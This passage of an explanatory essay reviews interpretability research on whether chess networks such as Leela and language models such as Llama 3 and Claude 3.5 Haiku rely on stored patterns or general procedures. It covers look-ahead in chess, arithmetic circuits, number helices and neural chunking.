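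It also plays well in new positions. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, only 1.33% of which start from a position in the training data. Its Lichess blitz rating was 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. In these games, Stockfish chose among the network's five best moves when the network rated all five at least 99% certain to win. It did this because the network has no record of its earlier moves and sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any.

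These results rule out a lookup table of whole positions, but they are compatible with a library of patterns, since a master's chunks also apply to new positions.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of weights the same. With 2 layers it solved 55% of puzzles, with 8 it solved 80%, and 16 or 32 layers made little further difference. (With 4 layers it solved only 41%, which is hard to explain.) So the task seems to need several steps in a row. Those steps could be calculation, or could build large patterns from smaller ones.

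### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner and colleagues searched for signs of look-ahead in Leela's 15-layer network. The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and they guessed that information about a future move would be in the activations for the squares that the move involves.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move. It kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, since these were more likely to require look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect its choice to move the knight to g6.

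To test this, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, which changed Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. They measured the damage by how far the log odds of the right move fell:

log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

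Here *p* is the probability that Leela assigns to the move. Replacing the activations on the third move's destination (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A fall of this size would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's destination matter for obvious reasons. Replacing the activations on the most important of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

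For look-ahead to influence the choice, information about h4 has to reach g6. In a chess transformer like Leela, *attention heads* carry information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which set how much passes between each pair of squares. In one of Leela's 360 heads, the largest entry in 30% of puzzles was the one that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and did much more damage than setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero.

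Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the piece that makes that move from carrying information away from the square it lands on. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

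Researchers trained a probe to read the third move's destination from Leela's activations. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

These experiments show that Leela represents a future move and that its choice depends on that representation, but they don't quite show that it calculates the move. A player who has seen many knight sacrifices on g6 might remember the rook's mate along with the sacrifice, as one stored sequence. The movement heads count against this explanation, because they link squares according to how a piece moves, wherever it stands, which would be of little use in recalling a memorised sequence.

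Part of the mechanism may be specialised, though. In 83% of the selected puzzles, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually because Black captures a sacrificed piece. This was true of only 47% of puzzles before selection, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature. The experiments also covered only hard positions, and Leela may not look ahead at all in easy ones.

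Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer puzzles and found effects of the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. The head that carries information back from the third move does the same for these later moves. It responds most strongly when a player moves to a square, the opponent replies on that square, and the player then moves somewhere else, whether this happens in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. We would expect a procedure to reuse one part for the same step at several depths, whereas a collection of memorised sequences would not need to.

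But the same head responds weakly or not at all to some other sequences. It also matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate, and a different head matters more in the rest. A compact procedure would treat all these cases alike.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compares the two lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But Cruz concludes that he cannot tell whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. I think Leela contains something of both a procedure and a library, because it reuses one step at different depths and has parts that work only in certain kinds of position.

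### Puzzles solved and then lost

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows that Leela's network can find the right move by look-ahead and still play a different one. Belle, by contrast, always played the move its search rated highest.

Researchers worked out which move Leela would choose after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the activations to the part of the network that outputs moves. They then had these shortened networks play each other.

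| Move read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly at first, barely changes from layer 5 to layer 10 (counting from 0), and then rises steeply. The moves from the middle layers are often bad, but they make sense as chess. In one puzzle the network first favours queen moves, then captures, then checks. At layer 12 it favours a quiet rook move, and it favours the winning knight sacrifice only at the end.

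The middle layers' ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking. If the network ran a single search and gradually refined the result, the two rankings should be more alike. The computation across layers looks more like a series of heuristics, with later ones correcting earlier ones.

Despite their low ratings, the middle layers can contain useful information that is not yet in a form the output stage can use. The probe for the third move was most accurate after layer 12, although a network cut off there plays like a weak amateur.

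On some puzzles, Leela reached the right answer in a middle layer but gave the wrong one at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved. They counted a puzzle only if Leela would have found the rest of the solution once given the first move.

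About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and most begin with a check or a capture. In 68% of cases, Leela replaces the right move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Leela also has a separate output that estimates who is winning. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move Leela plays.

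Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed. The third move's square was again unusually important. Setting the single attention entry to zero again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, even though that move started with a low probability. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Look-ahead was still working, though the effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles.

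In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last block of calculations in the final layer, but something in that block outweighed it. Leela tended to play quiet moves instead of sacrifices, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe play.

They measured such preferences with formulas from an old version of Stockfish, which score a position for qualities such as king safety. For each layer they calculated

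*preference* = Σ *p*(*m*) × [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)]

where *p*(*m*) is the probability of move *m* and *c* is the score for one quality. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 20. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king, while late layers put more weight on protecting their own and reducing the opponent's threats.

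To test whether this shift causes the errors, they first used ordinary positions to find the direction in the activations that most increases the final preference for reducing threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions had much less effect.

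With the same change, Leela also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than recover lost answers. Puzzles tend to reward attack, and anything that makes Leela more aggressive should help with them. The 71.7% is therefore slightly less direct evidence that caution had suppressed those solutions, though the fact that the error occurs in the final layer still supports that explanation. The Stockfish formulas are also only a stand-in for whatever Leela represents.

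Sandmann and colleagues checked whether training had favored the safer moves. They ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training data, and it put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have learned the solutions. The safer move is presumably right in most of the positions that do come up, since the final layer adds nearly 600 Elo points to the network's overall strength.

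Leela therefore has both a look-ahead mechanism and a set of general heuristics, and its output depends on the balance between them. In experiments on human experts, a familiar solution kept players from finding a better one, whereas Leela's network finds the better move but gives it too little weight.

### Do the networks cope with Chess960?

A network that relies on patterns from ordinary chess should do worse when the starting position is shuffled, as in Chess960. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 270-million-weight network from Ruoss and colleagues, using 240 positions from strong Chess960 games. There were 40 positions for each of six concepts, including the knight outpost, which is a knight on an advanced square where enemy pawns can't easily drive it away.

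They trained probes to detect each concept from the network's activations. These are the accuracies for the probe that worked best:

| Concept | Trained and tested on ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
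| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than a real grasp of the concepts. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three kinds of probe they tried, so the drop of 10 to 20% they describe is too high for most of their results.

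The bigger problem is that the probe may have failed rather than the network. Suppose the network has a single feature for knight outposts that works equally well in ordinary chess and Chess960. In ordinary games, outposts often occur alongside certain pawn structures and king positions, so a probe trained on those games may learn to use these as clues too. The clues are less reliable in Chess960, so the probe gets worse even though the network's feature is unaffected.

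The last column doesn't settle this objection. Its probe was trained on Chess960 itself, so the type of position was the same in training and testing, and it did no better on outposts than the probe trained on ordinary chess. But it was trained on only 240 positions, with 1,024 activations for each, and a probe with so few examples could do badly whatever the network represents. Training a probe on equally few ordinary positions would show how much of the drop comes from the shortage of examples. A probe on a network with random weights, like the one Jenner and colleagues used, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself.

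Probes trained on ordinary chess still detected each concept in Chess960 more than 70% of the time, so whatever they detect carries over to some extent. I would not call that either memorisation or abstract understanding on this evidence. The study leaves open how far the network's concepts are tied to familiar positions.

Lomasov and colleagues also write that the network falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960. In the original paper, Ruoss and colleagues report a Chess960 rating of 1539 against other programs, down from 2054 in ordinary chess. But these ratings are for their smallest network, which has 9 million weights. The network that Lomasov and colleagues probed is 30 times larger, and the ratings don't show how much strength it loses.

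Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the larger size to predict Stockfish's best move, using the same collection of positions. On Lichess, which rates ordinary chess and Chess960 separately, it scored 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. The first score was better than 48.5% of players and the second better than 42.9%, so the network ranked lower in Chess960 despite its higher score.

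The network declined more clearly against weakened versions of Stockfish, coming third out of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Its rating fell by between 224 and 253 Elo points relative to each of its five opponents. It may have held up better on Lichess because people also lose the benefit of their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position.

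In unusual positions, the network made legal moves much more reliably than good ones. Mészáros and colleagues had removed from the training data all positions in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens. In puzzles with such positions, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour, the network still made a legal move 99.6% of the time. It solved 54.7% of these puzzles, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. They also tried boards with up to 15 white knights, where 90% of the network's moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

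A network that had stored whole configurations could not do this. A third queen moves the same way as the first, so the network must have learned something general about how pieces move. It relies more on familiar positions when choosing good moves, as we would expect if it also uses a library of stored patterns. Its knowledge of movement is still imperfect, since it makes some illegal moves on the boards full of knights, and a program with the rules written into it would make none.

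### How specific are the parts?

The experiments so far give little evidence of what the individual entries in such a library might be. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to identify them in a newer Leela network. They trained simplified replacements for its layers, in which only a few features are active at a time. For some features, they guessed what each one responds to, wrote the guess as an exact rule and used a program to check it on many positions.

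They measured *precision*, how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and *recall*, how often the feature is active when the rule holds.

| What the feature responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that one's own pawn can take | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square that one's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A square that an opponent's rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
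| A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The last feature is active in only a tenth of the cases its rule describes. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network often splits what people regard as one idea among several narrower features. If so, Leela stores many patterns where a chess book would list one, much as a discrimination net can store several variants of a castled king.

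These features are still more general than the exact chunks in CHREST, because "a square that one's own knight can reach" applies anywhere on the board. The table omits the features that the researchers could not interpret. *Transcoders*, one of the methods they used, have given similar results elsewhere. *Chessformer* (2026) describes 8,192 features from the chess network MAIA-3. Many of them respond to forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved.

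Lin and colleagues also traced how features combine, using a position in which White can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a different queen capture.

Three features carry the information that the bishop controls h7. Blocking that information reduced the probability of the mating move slightly, to 23.4%, and pushing all three features strongly the other way reduced it to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that Black's rook defends. The rook doesn't defend h7, but when the researchers switched this feature on there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. So the network sensibly combines separate facts about attack and defence.

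The network is also influenced by a white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%, and switching off the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the pawn makes the network too cautious by affecting how it judges threats to White's position.

A short program can check every legal move for mate in one and never miss it. If Leela contains such a check, its result doesn't determine the network's move in this position. The network behaves more like a bag of heuristics, where an irrelevant feature can change which move it picks. The forgotten puzzles show the same weakness in thousands of other positions.

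Lin and colleagues then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The overlap, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets, averaged 7%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. When the network strongly favoured one move, the overlap was under 2%, or about three features. In those positions, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, and those for the other move by less than 2%.

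Leela therefore seems to assess its candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. It could be using a different set of patterns for each move, or applying the same general steps to different squares, like a circuit version of the board-checking loop. Counting features can't distinguish these possibilities unless the same operation on two squares is counted only once.

### Human concepts without human games

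Chess networks can learn concepts that human players use to judge positions without being taught them by people. Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes that detected many of these concepts in AlphaZero's activations. Lisa Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have. Lin and colleagues describe these as specific to the machine, though humans can learn them.

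AlphaZero learned without human games, so its human-like concepts must come from chess itself and from the way it trained. Finding the same concepts in a network trained on human games would therefore not show that it had learned them from people. McGrath's results, like those from any probe, also don't show how AlphaZero uses the concepts. King safety could be part of a library that links positions to moves, or it could help AlphaZero evaluate the positions it reaches by looking ahead.

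Karvonen's language model did learn from human moves. Its only input is a written list of the moves so far, but according to Jenner and colleagues, it learned to keep track of the current position. A table of known games would not be enough for this, because most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before. The model needs a method that works for new sequences of moves, such as finding the last move to each square and checking whether the piece has since left. Its ability to track the position is therefore evidence of general knowledge about how moves change the board. It could still choose its next move mainly by recognising patterns in the position it has worked out.

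## What has been found inside language models trained on human text?

Nobody knows a short procedure for choosing good chess moves quickly, so researchers can't say exactly what one would look like inside a network. Addition is easier to study because it has a known procedure, column addition, that works for any two numbers. Researchers can check whether a language model uses it, stores the answers, or does something else.

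Most of the detailed studies used fairly old, small models: GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and Meta's smaller Llama 3 models (2024). Researchers gave these models sums and studied how they produced the answers without writing out any steps.

### Neurons that vote

Nikankin and colleagues based the idea of a bag of heuristics on studies of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign of an arithmetic problem to the last position of the prompt, where neurons in the second half of the network then compute the answer.

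To check that they had found the parts that matter (the *circuit*), the researchers held everything else in the network at its average activation and calculated

*F* = (*S*(circuit) − *S*(nothing)) / (*S*(whole model) − *S*(nothing))

where *S* is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any answer. *F* averaged 0.96 over the four operations, which Nikankin and colleagues describe as 96% of the model's performance. This doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of problems right. Suppose *S* is 0.5 with nothing working and 0.98 with the circuit working. Then *F* is 0.96, but some wrong number still has the highest score.

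About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough to keep *F* high. Some respond when the result falls within a certain range, and others respond to a remainder (such as whether the first number is even), a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one such heuristic. They counted a match if the problems that most activated the neuron overlapped by at least 60% with the problems the heuristic describes. The 91% is generous, because they also chose the categories by looking at the neurons.

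Switching neurons off is a better test, because it would damage a library and a procedure differently. Removing one entry from a multiplication table spoils one answer, while removing a step from column multiplication spoils nearly all of them. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. The damage was therefore wider than from a missing table entry but narrower than from a missing step. Most answers stayed correct because several heuristics support each problem.

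This result is consistent with a bag of heuristics, but it doesn't fully rule out a procedure. A network could carry out "add the last digits" with a separate neuron for each digit, like the board-checking loop rebuilt as a circuit. Removing one neuron would then damage only some sums.

The model's errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

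Unlike children, who move from counting to remembering, Pythia-6.9B showed no change of method between training step 23,000 and the end of training at step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and at every stage they accounted for most of what the heuristic neurons contributed. The model could have used a different method before step 23,000, when it was still poor at arithmetic.

### Numbers on a helix

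Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. They then asked how the activations for a number *a* change as *a* increases, and found that nine quantities describe most of what matters for addition:

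*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each sine and cosine pair places the number on a circle. On the circle with *T* = 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share a position because they have the same last digit. The plain *a* stretches the circle into a helix, like the thread of a screw, so these numbers are at different points along it.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the helix values for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. Activations compressed to the same number of dimensions by a standard method raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the standard method on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything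 the model represents about numbers.

A model that represents numbers as points on circles can add them by rotation, like turning the hand of a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method in 2023 in small networks trained only on sums that wrap round, such as 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why such a network uses several circles. On one circle, the right answer gets the highest score but its neighbours score nearly as high, and other circles turning at different speeds help separate them.

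When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices representing those numbers to the last position. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons are enough to get 80% of the problems right, and replacing those neurons' inputs with simple wave approximations preserves about three-quarters of their performance.

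Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find out how the neurons get from two helices to the helix for the sum. They suspect something like the rule

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

but could not isolate it in the model. This is the step that would make the method a procedure. A network could also reach the right angle by combining many neurons that each handle a limited set of cases. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of the other models', and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be one method among several.

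### 36 + 59 in three descriptions

On a circle with period *T*, a number that leaves remainder *r* when divided by *T* has an angle of *r*/*T* of a full turn. To add 36 and 59 by rotation, the model would add their angles on each circle.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
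| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

Without noise, the last circle would be enough to identify the sum, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. If noise in the activations shifts an angle by up to 15°, this circle can only narrow the sum to between 91 and 99. Neighbours on the circle with period 10 are 36° apart, so the same noise leaves the last digit clear. That digit is 5, so the sum must be 95, the only number in the range that ends in 5.

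The AI company Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model adds 36 and 59. The method, described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, is to train a simplified replacement for the model's neurons, as Lin and colleagues did with Leela. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, so together they give 95.

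The second path works like part of an addition table. A complete table of last digits needs only 55 entries if order doesn't matter, whereas a table of sums for every ordered pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000. The path doesn't carry anything to the tens, because the rough estimate supplies them. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, however, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing and the method from practice at predicting text, so the two need not match.

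A bag of heuristics can also produce 95. In an invented example, one neuron adds a point to every answer from 80 to 100, a second to every answer from 90 to 120, a third to multiples of 5, and a fourth to odd numbers. Only 95 gets a point from all four, so it has the highest score.

These three descriptions agree more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds only to high values on the circle with period 2 will pick out odd or even numbers. With period 10 it will pick out certain last digits, and with period 100 a range of neighbouring numbers. The range and remainder neurons in one account could therefore be the same neurons that another describes as waves. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this, reporting that a small set of addition neurons in a Llama model can be grouped by these periods. To a large extent, the helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics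 describe what individual neurons do with that representation.

The accounts still differ on how general the central step is. A true rotation handles 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 in the same way, whereas a table has a separate entry for each. Anthropic's features look like separate entries, but its method describes activity using only a few active features at a time, so it may tend to show separate entries even where one operation produced them. Fitting smooth waves, on the other hand, could hide real differences between cases.

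Neither account describes a fully general procedure. Llama 3 reads any number up to 999 as a single unit, and the researchers tested only those numbers. It reads longer numbers in several pieces, so it needs some further method for them. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, which would be odd if the model used one scheme for all numbers. Both research teams note that models reading numbers digit by digit may add differently.

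### The same parts in other settings

A library can be narrow because it holds few cases or because it is usable only when a problem appears in a familiar form. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 + 9 is not narrow in the second way, since it also became active in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs, and academic references. In one reference, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

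Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this more systematically in three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They gave each model the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code. A small core of neurons mattered in all three forms and followed the same kinds of heuristic in each. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying the core neurons' activations from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

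Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the shared neurons being in the wrong state, not from the model using different circuits. The overlap between the forms is good evidence that the neurons are shared. The repairs are weaker evidence about the cause of the failures, because the copied activations may already contain the answer by that stage, in which case they would correct the output whatever had gone wrong earlier.

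*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the Llama model also uses addition to answer questions about concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as the hours of the day. The model used circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, as it does in ordinary addition, rather than a separate circle for each cycle. Probes trained only on addition could locate these circles, and changing the activations along them changed the answers to the cyclic questions. The model seems to have applied a skill it already had instead of storing a separate set of answers.

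### Two-step facts, rhymes and a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could store a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it could first find the state and then its capital. The direct method needs many more links as the number of questions grows. For 1,000 cities in 50 states and ten facts about each state, it needs 10,000 links, while the two-step method needs 1,000 from cities to states and 500 from states to facts.

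The model activated features for Texas before producing "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, its output changed to "Sacramento". They also found signs of a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path through Texas. The separate facts are library entries, and the model can chain them in a way that also works for other states.

In another example, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Changing these features at the line break affected the last word, but changing them at later positions had no effect. The model represented a future word and used it, much as Leela represents a future move. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps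 because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

The researchers also described to the model a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked for one other symptom to check. The model suggested disturbed vision. Features for the patient's condition had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and more weakly for gallbladder disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which points to a gallbladder disorder. The doctors Arthur Elstein studied worked in a similar way. But this is one textbook case, and real diagnoses are usually less clear.

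Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. These examples show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine stored facts in several steps within a single pass, but not how often it does. On prompts the method could not explain, the model may rely more on messy collections of heuristics, which would be harder to diagram clearly.

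### Looking for chunks in a network

In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of a chunk from psychology. They looked for patterns of activity across many neurons that recur when the same thing recurs in the text, and developed three methods for finding them in different circumstances.

For small networks, they sort each neuron's activation into a few levels, write the state of the whole network as a string of digits, and merge strings that often follow one another. This resembles the way a computer compresses a file. For large networks, they start with a known word, such as "cheese", and average the activations over all its occurrences. A neuron joins the chunk if its activation always stays close to its own average. One that reads 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three occurrences might qualify, while one that reads −2, 0 and 3 would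 not. New activity counts as an instance of the chunk if

(1/*d*) × Σ (*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)² ≤ Δ

where *h*ᵢ is the new activation of neuron *i*, *m*ᵢ is its average, the sum covers the neurons in the chunk, *d* is the number of neurons in the layer, and Δ is the largest deviation seen in the training examples. The third method needs no chosen words. It learns a dictionary of typical activity patterns, and Wu and colleagues used it to find 2,000 patterns in each layer of Llama3-8B as the model read Jane Austen's *Emma*.

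In Llama3-8B, the second method distinguished "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" with few errors. It also found a pattern for a type of story in which somebody goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. After learning from 20 such stories and 13 others, the method picked out new stories of this type, so the pattern was not tied to particular sentences. But with so few examples, the method may have relied on something else the 20 stories had in common, such as the subject of food.

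Wu and colleagues then switched chunks on and off. Setting the relevant neurons to their "cheese" values made Llama3-8B's text drift towards the topic of cheese. Setting them to zero could make the model avoid the word even when the prompt encouraged it. They illustrate these effects with examples but don't give a success rate. It would also help to know whether setting the same number of other neurons to zero has a similar effect.

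In a separate experiment, a small network failed to reuse what it had learned. Wu and colleagues trained two identical networks to predict sequences containing the "words" ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, then introduced ABCDLMN, which joins parts of two old words. One network learned the new word without help and did badly at first. In the other, each time D appeared, the researchers inserted the state that normally follows J and K, which made the network predict L next. This network predicted the new word more accurately. Both networks had evidently stored the ending LMN, but the unaided one could not easily use it in a new place. If they had learned a compact procedure for joining parts of words, the help would have been unnecessary. These networks were tiny and read one letter at a time, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

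The chunks found in networks are weaker evidence for a library of stored patterns than the word "chunk" suggests. In chess, a chunk is a group of pieces stored in a player's long-term memory, but in this study it is any recurring pattern of network activity. A machine doing column multiplication would also return to the same state each time it carried a 4. Recurring activity shows that a network represents similar things in similar ways, which it would need to do whether it used stored patterns or followed a procedure.

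### Newer models and training in reasoning

Naganna and colleagues published in 2026 but studied models from 2024. Companies have since released much stronger models, many of which are also trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These newer models may add numbers by the same methods inside a single pass, or they may have learned better ones. Studies of GPT-J and Llama 3 can't show which.

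Written reasoning helps models with harder calculations. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models with and without extended reasoning. Both kinds did very well at addition, but every model without reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and division. Accuracy on these improved only when models could write at length, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or word fragments) on a single calculation.

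Writing down interim results lets a model carry out a procedure too long for a single pass, but each small step could still rely on memorized digit sums or a collection of heuristics. A correct result doesn't show which method the model followed in its written work, and the length of that work suggests the method was far from compact.

It is also unclear how much of this ability comes from the extra training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model from 2024, before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts instead of training it to copy text. The original model got 29 school-level word problems wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but the trained model got them right. When the original model could also choose less likely tokens, it solved these problems 23.5% of the time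 on a single attempt, and solved every one at least once in 64 attempts.

So for these problems, brief training mostly made the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. Some of the 64 attempts may have reached the right number by faulty reasoning, which would exaggerate the original model's ability. The study also found that longer training could modestly improve the model's reasoning. In the chess network that Sandmann and colleagues examined, a good move was also present but had too little weight in the final choice. A network can therefore give better answers after training because it chooses better among the methods it already had. Finding out whether it also learned a more general method would require examining the network before and after training.

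## Does pattern-based human skill imply pattern-based networks?

Some writers use research on human experts as a guide to neural networks. Fabrizio Falchi, of Italy's National Research Council, likens deep learning to an expert's intuition. He suggests trusting a network under the two conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for professionals, which he adapts to mean a regular environment and a large, representative set of examples. The blog post *Pattern machines that we don’t understand* (2025) moves from Klein's work on experts to the brain's wiring and then to early computer models of neurons.

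The comparison needs a reason why facts about people should carry over to networks. Perhaps the task can't be done well without a library of patterns, perhaps networks learn the library from human data, or perhaps brains and networks learn in similar ways. An objection to one of these reasons often doesn't affect the others. The numbered arguments below are reconstructions, and the writers cited might not accept every premise.

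### Does the task demand a library?

1. Chess masters play well because they have stored tens of thousands of patterns.
2. They need that many because chess has no short solution.
3. A network that plays well has to solve the same problem.
4. So the network also contains a large library.

The second premise is the weak one, because Belle and Goldberg's formula did well with very little stored knowledge. The large library of patterns that human experts store may therefore reflect people's limits rather than what the task requires.

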